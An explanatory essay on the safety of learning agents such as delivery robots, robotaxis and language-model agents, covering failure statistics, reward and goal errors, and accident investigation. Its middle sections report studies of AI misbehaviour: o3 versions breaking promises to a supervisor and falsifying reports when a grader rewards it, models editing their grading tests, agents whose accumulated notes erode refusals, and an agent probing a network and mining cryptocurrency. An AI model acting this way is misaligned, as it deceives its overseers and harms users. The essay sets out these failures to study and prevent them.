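# Learning from accidents and assessing worst-case outcomes in robots and other learning agents

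## Robots that learn, and what "worst case" means

Learning agents are machines and programs that choose actions using a rule learned from data or by trial and error. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse arms, delivery robots and some software assistants. Engineers decide what such an agent learns from and what counts as doing well, but they do not specify what it will do in every situation. This makes its accidents hard to deal with, because the fault may not be in any line of code that a reviewer could have caught, and it may be so rare that months of ordinary testing do not reveal it. The people responsible for the system have to learn from past accidents and also estimate the risk of accidents that have not yet happened.

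A delivery robot is a convenient example because its task is simple and its record is partly public. Starship Technologies' robots carry up to 15 kilograms of food or parcels along pavements and cross roads without a driver. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, one of them entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked hard to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine were hurt, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Pepe Aaviksoo, who runs Starship's operations, said the company's robots had already crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) reported.

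### How a robot comes by its policy

A policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. For the delivery robot, the observation might be camera images, a position on a map and its own speed. The action might be a wheel speed and a steering angle, or just "wait" or "go". The policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and learning means adjusting those values.

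One way to do this is imitation, which roboticists also call behaviour cloning. People drive the robot by remote control while a computer records each observation and the action the human took. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded observation is close to the human's action. This doesn't teach the network why the human waited at a red light. If the drivers only met red lights when traffic was moving, "wait while cars are moving" fits the recordings as well as "wait while the light is red".

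The other way is trial and error, or reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward. A designer might give the robot 1 point for reaching the far kerb, take away 1,000 for a collision and deduct a little for every second of waiting. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, which is the average over many episodes. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, in this case one crossing. Early attempts go badly, so most training happens in simulation. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied two such agents, a simulated car rewarded for moving forward without crashing and a simulated humanoid rewarded for staying on its feet.

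Working robots mix learned parts with parts that engineers wrote. Starship maps its delivery areas in advance and lets its robots cross roads only at places marked as suitable, according to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022). Neural networks interpret the camera images. An article in The Robot Report describes how engineers also give the network a hint about whether the robot is on a pavement or a road crossing.

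It also matters when the learning happens. A team can train a policy, freeze it, test it and release it, so that the robots in use run the policy that passed the test. Alternatively, a robot may adjust its own policy as it works, or the company may gather data from the whole fleet, retrain centrally and send out a new version. Starship appears to retrain centrally. Its 2,700 robots make 100,000 road crossings a day, and the company continually trains its models on data from about 200 million crossings, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. This gives the company rare situations to learn from that no test track would supply, but it also means that last year's safety record was set by an earlier version of the policy.

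### Failure, accident, near miss, hazard

Everyday speech runs these four words together, and the methods for dealing with them differ.

A failure is an episode whose outcome breaks a stated safety requirement, whether or not anyone is hurt. The requirement has to be set before episodes can be judged against it. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if their simulated humanoid's head dropped below a fixed height or if the car hit a wall. If the delivery robot's requirement is "never enter a crossing on red", the Tallinn episode was a failure before the bus driver braked, and would have been one even on an empty street.

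An accident is an event in which harm occurs, including damage to property. In Philadelphia in 2026, a food delivery robot entered a crossing against the signal and was hit by a truck. Fox 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* reports that the robot rolled on with a damaged wheel, and mentions no injuries. The robot's failure was much the same as in Tallinn, but the other traffic on the road was different, and the policy had no control over that. Accidents can also happen without any failure by the robot, for instance when it crosses on green and a speeding car runs the light and hits it.

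A near miss is an event in which harm was narrowly avoided. Medicine uses the term the same way. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, describes a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused injury, illness or damage but by luck did not. If the Tallinn bus had carried no standing passengers and stopped a metre short, the same red-light crossing would have been a near miss, and quite possibly nobody would have reported it.

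Finally, a hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings, and it exists before anything goes wrong. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot at the Tallinn crossing, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where it stood. If that is right, the hazard was a weakness in reading signals against a bright background. The robot would have had this weakness all day, but it would have shown only at certain junctions after dark.

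### Three meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can mean the worst outcome seen so far, the rare, bad outcomes in the tail of a probability distribution, or the worst outcome possible under stated assumptions. Each meaning requires different evidence, and people often mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

Records show the worst outcome seen so far. Before October 2026, the last reported collision between a bus and a delivery robot in Tallinn was in April 2020, when a robot drove into a bus's wheel and hurt nobody. Anyone who took that as the worst case would have planned only for minor damage to a robot. In Chicago in March 2026, a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of a bus shelter. The company told reporters it was its first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate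 incidents*.

Records of this kind tend to get worse with exposure. If outcomes come independently from one unchanging distribution and no two are equally severe, the worst of 2,000 episodes is as likely to fall in the second thousand as in the first. A fleet that doubles its number of crossings therefore has an even chance of breaking its own record. This also assumes that the record is complete. Maria Pashkevich, head of road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration, said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that the agency had registered no accident with human casualties involving a delivery robot, but that some might have gone unreported. A national register also leaves out other countries. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that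 one of its robots knocked her down and kept ramming her.

The bad tail is defined by probability. If every crossing the fleet will make next year were ranked by how badly it ends, the tail would be the worst of them, say one in 10,000. Assessing it means estimating how likely a crossing is to land there and how bad the outcome is when it does. The simplest measure is the failure probability. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) writes it as the expected value of f(x), where x is a scenario drawn as scenarios occur in operation, and f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends unsafely and 0 otherwise. Evidence about the tail therefore has to come from a sample with a known relation to real use. Testers can draw situations as they naturally occur, or pick dangerous ones more often and correct for this by weighting (importance sampling).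 Simulated episodes are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the street, and He and colleagues warn that the gap between the two can lead testers to underestimate the risk.

The worst outcome possible under stated assumptions doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. Suppose the robot crosses a 10-metre-wide road at 2 metres per second, which takes five seconds. Assume also that no car exceeds 50 kilometres per hour and that the sensors detect every vehicle within 90 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 69 metres in five seconds, so if the robot sets off only when it detects nothing, no car can reach it before it gets to the far kerb. This conclusion requires no testing and holds for every driver, however unusual, as long as the assumptions are true. But it fails if a car can travel at 80 kilometres per hour, because that car would cover 111 metres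 in five seconds and could hit the robot after starting beyond the sensors' range.

The evidence needed here is a proof that covers every case, plus reasons to believe its assumptions, which are usually harder to provide. Starship describes sensors that detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, but that is a maximum. The proof requires a minimum detection distance that holds in rain, in the dark and when a parked van blocks the view. Proofs of this type, called guarantees in the technical literature, have worked for fairly simple systems. He and colleagues knew of no one who had shown that a driverless car would never crash in real traffic.

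### What a clean test shows

A short calculation can turn the record of 4,000 successful crossings in Tallinn into a statement about the probability of failure.

Let p be the true failure probability, and suppose a team runs n independent trials under the same conditions. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

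(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives this exact form for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. To simplify it, take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

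p ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They gave the rule for sample sizes above 30. The last column below applies the bound to 100,000 crossings, roughly the number Starship's fleet makes in a day.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Failures per 100,000 crossings at the exact bound |
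|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.3 | about 25,900 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.1 | about 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 | about 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.0000999 | 0.0001 | about 10 |

A thousand crossings without a failure are compatible with a failure probability as high as about 1 in 333, or 300 failures a day across the fleet. Thirty thousand crossings without a failure lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the threshold that He and colleagues cite for robots that handle objects (10⁻⁴ per item). They cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, which by the same rule would take three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate.

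Robotics experiments often have far fewer trials than this. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports success rates from ten trials per method and task, and its table of intervals shows that ten successes out of ten still allow a true success rate of 72%. (It uses a slightly different formula with two-sided limits, hence 28% failures and not 26%.)

When a test does produce failures, the same reasoning applies with more terms. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, finds the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had only a small chance of occurring, and passes the policy if that value is below the highest failure probability the operator will accept. Counting the Tallinn junction as one failure in about 4,001 crossings raises the 95% bound from 1 in 1,333 before the accident to about 1 in 840 after it. Even the new bound is rough, since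 the junction attracted attention because of the accident.

The rule also depends on conditions that street data rarely meet. The trials have to resemble later use. If only 300 of those 4,000 crossings took place after dark, the upper bound on the failure probability in the dark is no better than 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups of patients in the same way. The trials also have to be independent, but a billboard that confuses the robot on Monday evening will probably confuse it again on Tuesday. Someone has to notice the failures, and a crossing on red with no traffic could easily be logged as a success. The policy has to stay the same, so the old count may no longer apply after any retraining.

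Choosing among several policies also lowers confidence in the bound. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) considers a team that tests each policy separately and keeps the one with the lowest bound. With 20 policies and 95% confidence in each bound, the chance that all 20 bounds hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so this argument supports only 36% confidence in the chosen policy's bound.

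However, 3/n is a pessimistic limit, so it is a poor best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when analysts multiply several such limits.

### Why a good average says little about rare harm

The robot described earlier earns 1 point per crossing and loses 1,000 for a collision. Ignoring the deduction for waiting, a policy that never collides averages 1.00 points per crossing, and one that collides once in 100,000 crossings averages 0.99. Training to maximize the average therefore favors the safe policy only slightly, and a small gain in speed elsewhere could outweigh the difference. Testing is also unlikely to distinguish the two, because the dangerous policy has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 trial crossings without a collision. At 100,000 crossings a day, it would cause about one collision a day.

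Uesato and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. Their trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing situations at random would need roughly three times that many episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the 300,000 used to train the agent. They then took 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training and tried to pick out the most reliable by random testing. In these tests 36 versions never fell, so the results could not distinguish between those 36. A search for difficult starting positions soon exposed the weak versions, and the policy it selected was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

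## How learned behaviour comes to cause harm

Learned behaviour comes to cause harm in several ways, each leaving different evidence. Someone who mistakes one for another is likely to fix the wrong thing.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

The reward used in training only approximates what the designer wanted. A robot arm that earns points for setting down a plate loses none for knocking over a glass on the way, unless the reward also penalises breakage. *OopsieVerse* (2026), which uses a simulator that tracks damage to objects, tested such a reward by subtracting a penalty from the task reward in proportion to the damage. A policy that learned plate-placing from scratch with this penalty finished safely in over 80% of attempts, while the version it was compared with almost never did.

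The problem is easy to spot in a case like this, because the score is high even though there is broken glass on the floor. It is much harder to spot when the reward matches what the designer wants in every situation that anyone checks.

Many language models now learn by reinforcement from an automated grader, such as a program that tests the code they write. Such a model may come to aim at whatever the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards the right things, this model behaves the same as one with the intended aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model had learned about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

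The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, first described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A language model expanded each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and style guides. The team trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

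The documents had to state a preference for both parties. In early trials they covered only one party, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a shift towards the grader's preference could have been an effort to serve the user.

For some behaviour f, let R be the share of runs in which the model shows it. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f).

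A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the developer.

Most of the tests concerned harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The team applied them to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party the documents set against it. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the versions differed comparatively little in how much they favoured one over the other. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone the documents mentioned.

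Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

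Someone who compared the two versions only under a grader that rewards honesty would have judged the later one more honest, at 9% against 24%. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator.

The trend calls for caution because it comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. The team tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in nearly every test, but in three of four evaluations it placed the model trained to please users slightly on the grader's side. The size of the effect also varies a good deal. Redwood Research, another safety group, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded them. On one coding habit, the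 average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in one of these models, up from 33 in its original version, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

### A cue that stops holding

A policy can learn the wrong thing even when the reward is right. The standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end of the level.

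The reward in this game was exactly what the designers wanted, but "go to the coin" and "go right until the wall" earned the same points in every training episode, so nothing in training favoured the first. The delivery robot has the same problem, because it learned to wait from drivers who met red lights only in moving traffic. Højmark and colleagues mention a case outside games, in which a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

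This mechanism can be recognised because the agent remains skilled while pursuing the wrong goal. A robot with a failing sensor may hesitate or wander, which at least warns the people nearby, whereas the CoinRun agent moved through the level competently but went to the wrong place. Tests run under the same conditions as the training will not expose the fault either, because the cue and the goal still coincide there. A tester has to deliberately create conditions in which they differ.

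The original experimenters also trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random, and the error became rarer as random placement became more common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that modest variation was enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

That is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which cue to vary. On a real street, daylight, traffic, pedestrians and the state of the signals all change together, and a designer may not learn which of them the policy relies on until two of them stop changing together. If Starship's explanation of the Tallinn accident is right, darkness and a lit billboard had this effect at a junction where thousands of earlier crossings had gone well.

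### Damage done while learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can cause harm before there is a finished policy to evaluate, because it discovers that an action is bad by taking it. Training in simulation avoids much of this harm, but simulators omit some features of the real world, so some learning still has to happen on real machines.

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, describe a small four-legged robot that they built to withstand the physical wear of learning. It can learn to walk from scratch in about an hour. With one of the two learning methods they tried, training begins with about four minutes of random movement, a phase the team shortened partly to spare the hardware. During the robot's development, repeated impacts wore away the tips of its feet, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked, and one leg broke in the middle of an experiment. The team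 added rubbery socks and strengthened the weak parts.

The reward in these experiments measured only progress in the right direction. A learning curve plots the reward, so it can climb steadily while the feet wear down. Evidence of this mechanism therefore tends to turn up outside the training results, for instance in a repair log. Damage done by software agents can also be missing from the training results. In *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers of one such agent report learning of its unsafe behaviour from a firewall, which had flagged attempts to probe an internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

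An agent can also learn from its accidents. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, connected a general-purpose coding agent to real robots and let it write and revise its own control programs. After a mobile robot hit a cabinet, the agent added a check that the space was clear before every turn of the base. Learning this way is acceptable when the obstacle is a cabinet in a test, but a robot that had to learn to keep clear of people in the same way would injure someone first.

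### Safe behaviour that wears away in use

A policy can also pass its safety tests and then become less safe through the learning that was meant to improve it. Most of the recent evidence concerns agents built on language models. Many of these agents learn by taking notes, without changing the neural network. After each task, the software stores a short summary of what worked, and when a new task arrives, it gives the relevant summaries to the model along with the instructions. The network is the same one that passed the tests, but the agent's policy has changed because the notes influence what it does.

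Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect notes over three rounds of ordinary software repair, then asked it for harmful code. They also tested an agent after a program had optimised its sequence of working steps for coding performance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran similar tests on seven language models. In some of these tests, set in a simulated household, the agents gathered experience only from harmless chores before receiving harmful instructions.

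| Experiment | What the agent gained in use | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Notes from software repair | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues, optimised workflow | A new sequence of steps | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o in a household | Notes from harmless chores | Harmful instructions carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |
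| Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a household | Notes from harmless chores | Harmful instructions carried out | 30.1% | 39.0% |

In the first row, the fall in refusals is larger than the rise in harm. The share of harmful requests that the coding agent completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it failed at many of the requests it had stopped refusing.

Longer inputs can also make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether this explained their results. They removed the notes and lengthened the agent's general instructions by the same amount. Harmful behaviour returned to roughly its original level, so the content of the notes must have been responsible. They read individual cases and found that the notes were mostly about how to get things done. A note on lighting a stove, for example, helps the agent cook dinner but doesn't cover when the stove should stay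 off.

They also found that the notes caused harm in a less obvious way, by teaching the agent the correct output format. In the household tests, this was the main cause in about 18% to 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe, depending on the model. Without the notes, the agent had failed to carry out the harmful instructions because its commands were malformed. Some of its earlier safety was therefore due to incompetence, and any improvement in its abilities would have removed it.

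The decline can be slow or sudden. When Shao and colleagues let models retrain their own networks on tasks they had generated, the models' safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps. Retraining can also make a network forget rare catastrophes. A simulated customer-service agent that learned from notes declined suddenly. Its results on ten test questions, repeated every ten rounds, stayed steady through round 50 and collapsed at round 60. According to its logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

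Repeating a safety test with the memory emptied can reveal this mechanism. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of drift, unsafe answers dropped substantially once the experimenters removed the accumulated memory. Simple remedies only partly help. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues added notes of past refusals, but the agents then started refusing harmless requests as well.

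The language models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the household was simulated. But the robots that Huang and colleagues describe learn in much the same way, with a fixed language model and a growing store of programs and notes. Habits can also pass from one agent to another. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports experiments in which successful rule-breaking spread through groups of agents by imitation.

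### One policy, many machines

The cars or robots in a fleet usually run the same policy, so they share its weaknesses. When conditions across a city expose a weakness, it appears in many machines at once.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car would ask a person elsewhere to confirm that it could go, and would wait at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

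Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. Around 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers began to slow down. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes stops in ordinary traffic as well as those at dark signals.

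City officials were more concerned with the consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's statement that the car drove on after over 96% of the stops. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars.

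Each of these cars was being cautious when it waited at a dark junction for an answer, and it might well have passed a test on its own. The danger came from the number of cars waiting at the same time, which an average per car or per mile does not capture. Suppose that each of 829 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment. The expected number stuck is 0.8, whether the cars get stuck independently or a single cause stops them all together. But if they get stuck independently, the chance of ten or more being stuck at once is roughly 1 in 50 million, while with a single cause the chance of all 829 being stuck is 1 in 1,000.

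Remote assistance also made the cars depend on each other, because they shared one queue. If 20 staff each answered one request a minute, they could handle 1,200 an hour. If 800 cars each asked for help once every two hours, they would send 400 requests an hour, well within that capacity. If a power cut made each car ask every 20 minutes, they would send 2,400 an hour, twice what the staff could answer, and the queue would grow. Waymo's actual spare capacity is unknown because, according to SFCTA, the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have struggled to reach anyone at all.

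An early sign of a fleet-wide fault is a sudden rise in identical reports from different machines. Waymo told the regulator that it had since set up an alert for jumps in requests about dead traffic signals.

### Where the contrast with ordinary faults breaks down

Mechanical faults mostly affect one machine. A brake wears down on one car at a time, and a mechanic can measure the wear. A programming fault is in every copy of the software, but an engineer can usually reproduce it, trace it to particular lines and change them. An engineer can often reproduce the failure of a learned policy too, if its parameters are fixed, but can trace it only to a very large set of those parameters, none of which is wrong by itself. Correcting the failure usually means more training, which can change the policy's behaviour in other situations.

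This difference is easy to exaggerate, because most of the cases above involve mistakes that people could have made with any machine. A robot's reward that leaves out damage is an incomplete specification, and engineers wrote those long before machines could learn. The drifting software agents depend on conventional programs that select what to store and how much of it to retrieve. When Zhao and colleagues raised the number of notes their agent received for each task, an ordinary setting, its behaviour became less safe. The Open Ant leg that broke was missing a screw, and Lupu and colleagues think this may have changed how the leg carried its load. Exploratory movements put stress on the leg, but so would many other uses, and a maintenance check might have prevented the break.

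The San Francisco stoppage is the most doubtful example of a fault in learned behaviour. Waymo's engineers introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was young and kept them as the fleet grew. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told The Business Journal (2025) that the stoppage did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes him as calling it an "operational management failure".

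Waymo might have avoided many of the long waits by letting its cars cross dark junctions without asking remote staff, by having more remote staff, or by suspending the service before 5 p.m. Only the first would have changed how the cars drive, and even that might have meant rewriting a rule that people had chosen, not retraining.

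## Recording and investigating an accident

Some of the evidence needed to tell which of these mechanisms caused a particular accident disappears within hours unless someone has arranged to keep it. Investigators therefore preserve the data first, then reconstruct the events, test the suspected causes and recommend changes. *Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, borrows its procedure from aviation, railways and hospitals, where investigators always ask what happened, why it happened and what would stop it from happening again.

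Investigators first preserve the data, because recorders overwrite old data and companies update their software. They then align the logs, video and witness statements on a single timeline. Winfield and colleagues recommend testing causes with why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph of the events that led to the accident and check each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The graph includes events that should have occurred but didn't, such as an alarm sounding. Finally, investigators make recommendations to whoever can act on them.

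In the framework's invented example, Rose, an elderly woman living alone, falls off a chair while reaching for a high cupboard. Her care robot is supposed to detect falls and call for help, but it doesn't. Its log shows that it had been losing its connection to the home's central hub on and off for a day and had asked aloud for help. Rose presumably did not understand the request. She would have fallen even without the robot, so it did not cause the fall. The investigators treat its failure to call for help as a second accident.

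The missing alarm is harder to explain because either of two failures was enough to prevent it. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, which was in a drawer, and the link that would have carried its signal from the hub to the robot was down. An investigator who corrects only one failure at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered to the bracelet alarm. Investigators therefore have to try combinations of changes too. The recommendations in Rose's case address both failures with a daily reminder to wear the bracelet and a way for the hub to call for help without the robot.

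Aviation safety investigators keep their work separate from assigning blame so that people will speak openly. Investigators of robot accidents have another reason to want cooperation, because the manufacturer usually holds the data and knows how to interpret it. Winfield and colleagues propose a team that includes independent experts and one of the manufacturer's senior engineers, led by an independent investigator. They also point out that most robots have no equivalent of an air accident agency. If a robot injured someone in an English care home, the case would go to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, and they doubt that either has the expertise to investigate it.

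### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it "ethical" because they thought it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft technical standard. The recorder stores sensor readings, the commands sent to the motors, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, with reasons where possible. It can also store camera images, sound, battery level, the state of the wireless connection and user commands. Every record has a date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior.

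Recorders have limited storage, so new data overwrites the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's event recorder may hold only 30 seconds. Leaving a robot running after an accident may therefore erase the evidence.

How often the recorder samples matters as much as what it samples. The draft suggests storing motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and camera images every ten seconds or so if the robot moves slowly. At those settings, a delivery robot that takes five seconds to cross a road would record its motor positions two or three times and have an even chance of recording no image. These are only suggested defaults for robots that work around people indoors and outdoors, and a street robot would need to record much more often.

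### What a learned policy adds

A learned policy has no readable rule to check the log against, so the most direct way to study its decision is to run the policy again. This requires three things that a recorder built for ordinary machines may not store.

One thing to record is the exact version of the model. If a company keeps retraining its models, as Starship does, a robot examined a month after an accident may be running a different policy. The draft standard makes the robot's version number optional and has no dedicated field for the network's parameters, although manufacturers can add their own fields. Instead of the whole network, the recorder can store a short code that identifies the parameters, provided that the company keeps every version it releases.

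The recorder should store exactly what the network received, including any map data and instructions, because a policy can be close to the boundary between two actions. If a network scores "go" at 0.51 and "wait" at 0.49, the detail lost by compressing an image could reverse the result. For agents that learn by taking notes, the input also includes those notes. Messages from remote staff are input too. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported, from a separate inquiry in Austin, that a remote agent had wrongly told a car that a school bus's signals were not active.

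Finally, some policies choose partly at random. A language model usually picks each word at random, with more probable words picked more often, and a policy trained by trial and error may pick its actions the same way. The software generates these choices from a starting number called a seed. Suppose a robot in a certain scene enters the road on red once in 1,000 times. An investigator who reruns the scene with a new seed will almost certainly see the robot wait, and may conclude that the policy was sound. By the rule of three, the investigator would need about 3,000 reruns with new seeds for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but could reproduce it in a single rerun with the original seed.

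### Rehearsing an investigation

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, developed the recorder and staged accidents to test it. One early exercise took place online, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the team did not know how much a staged injury would distress people. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers played witnesses who came upon the aftermath of an accident. In this version of Rose's story, she lies on the floor while the robot moves back and forth beside her. Her legs have bruises consistent with a collision with the robot. The volunteers decided what they would do, and later described what they remembered and what they thought had happened.

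The project's third simulated accident, on 21 February 2024, used a real powered exoskeleton, worn on the arms to help the wearer lift loads. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the accident, which was set in a warehouse. Volunteers played the wearer (Paul), his co-worker (Mike), a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot. Two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

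In the story, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped responding when he tried to protect himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

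The investigators examined the scene and the machine, interviewed everyone and then read the log. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle-activity sensors. They were confident that the box fell because the exoskeleton lost power, since every reading had dropped to zero while Paul was lifting. They were right, as the organisers had planned to cut the power.

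They recommended keeping co-workers at a safe distance, requiring work to stop when a manager orders a stop, designing the machine so that a power failure cannot lock it under load, and adding an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

The zeros were weaker evidence than this success suggests, since a broken recorder could also have produced them. The team later recommended a regular "heartbeat" record to show that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators also found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert. In hindsight, they would have read it before the interviews to help them ask better questions, though they warned that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

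This was only one trial, and the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had helped write the framework (see the author list of *Robot Accident Investigation* and the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project*). It is not yet known how well outsiders would do with the same evidence.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo, and an operator in the driver's seat was there to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. It does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

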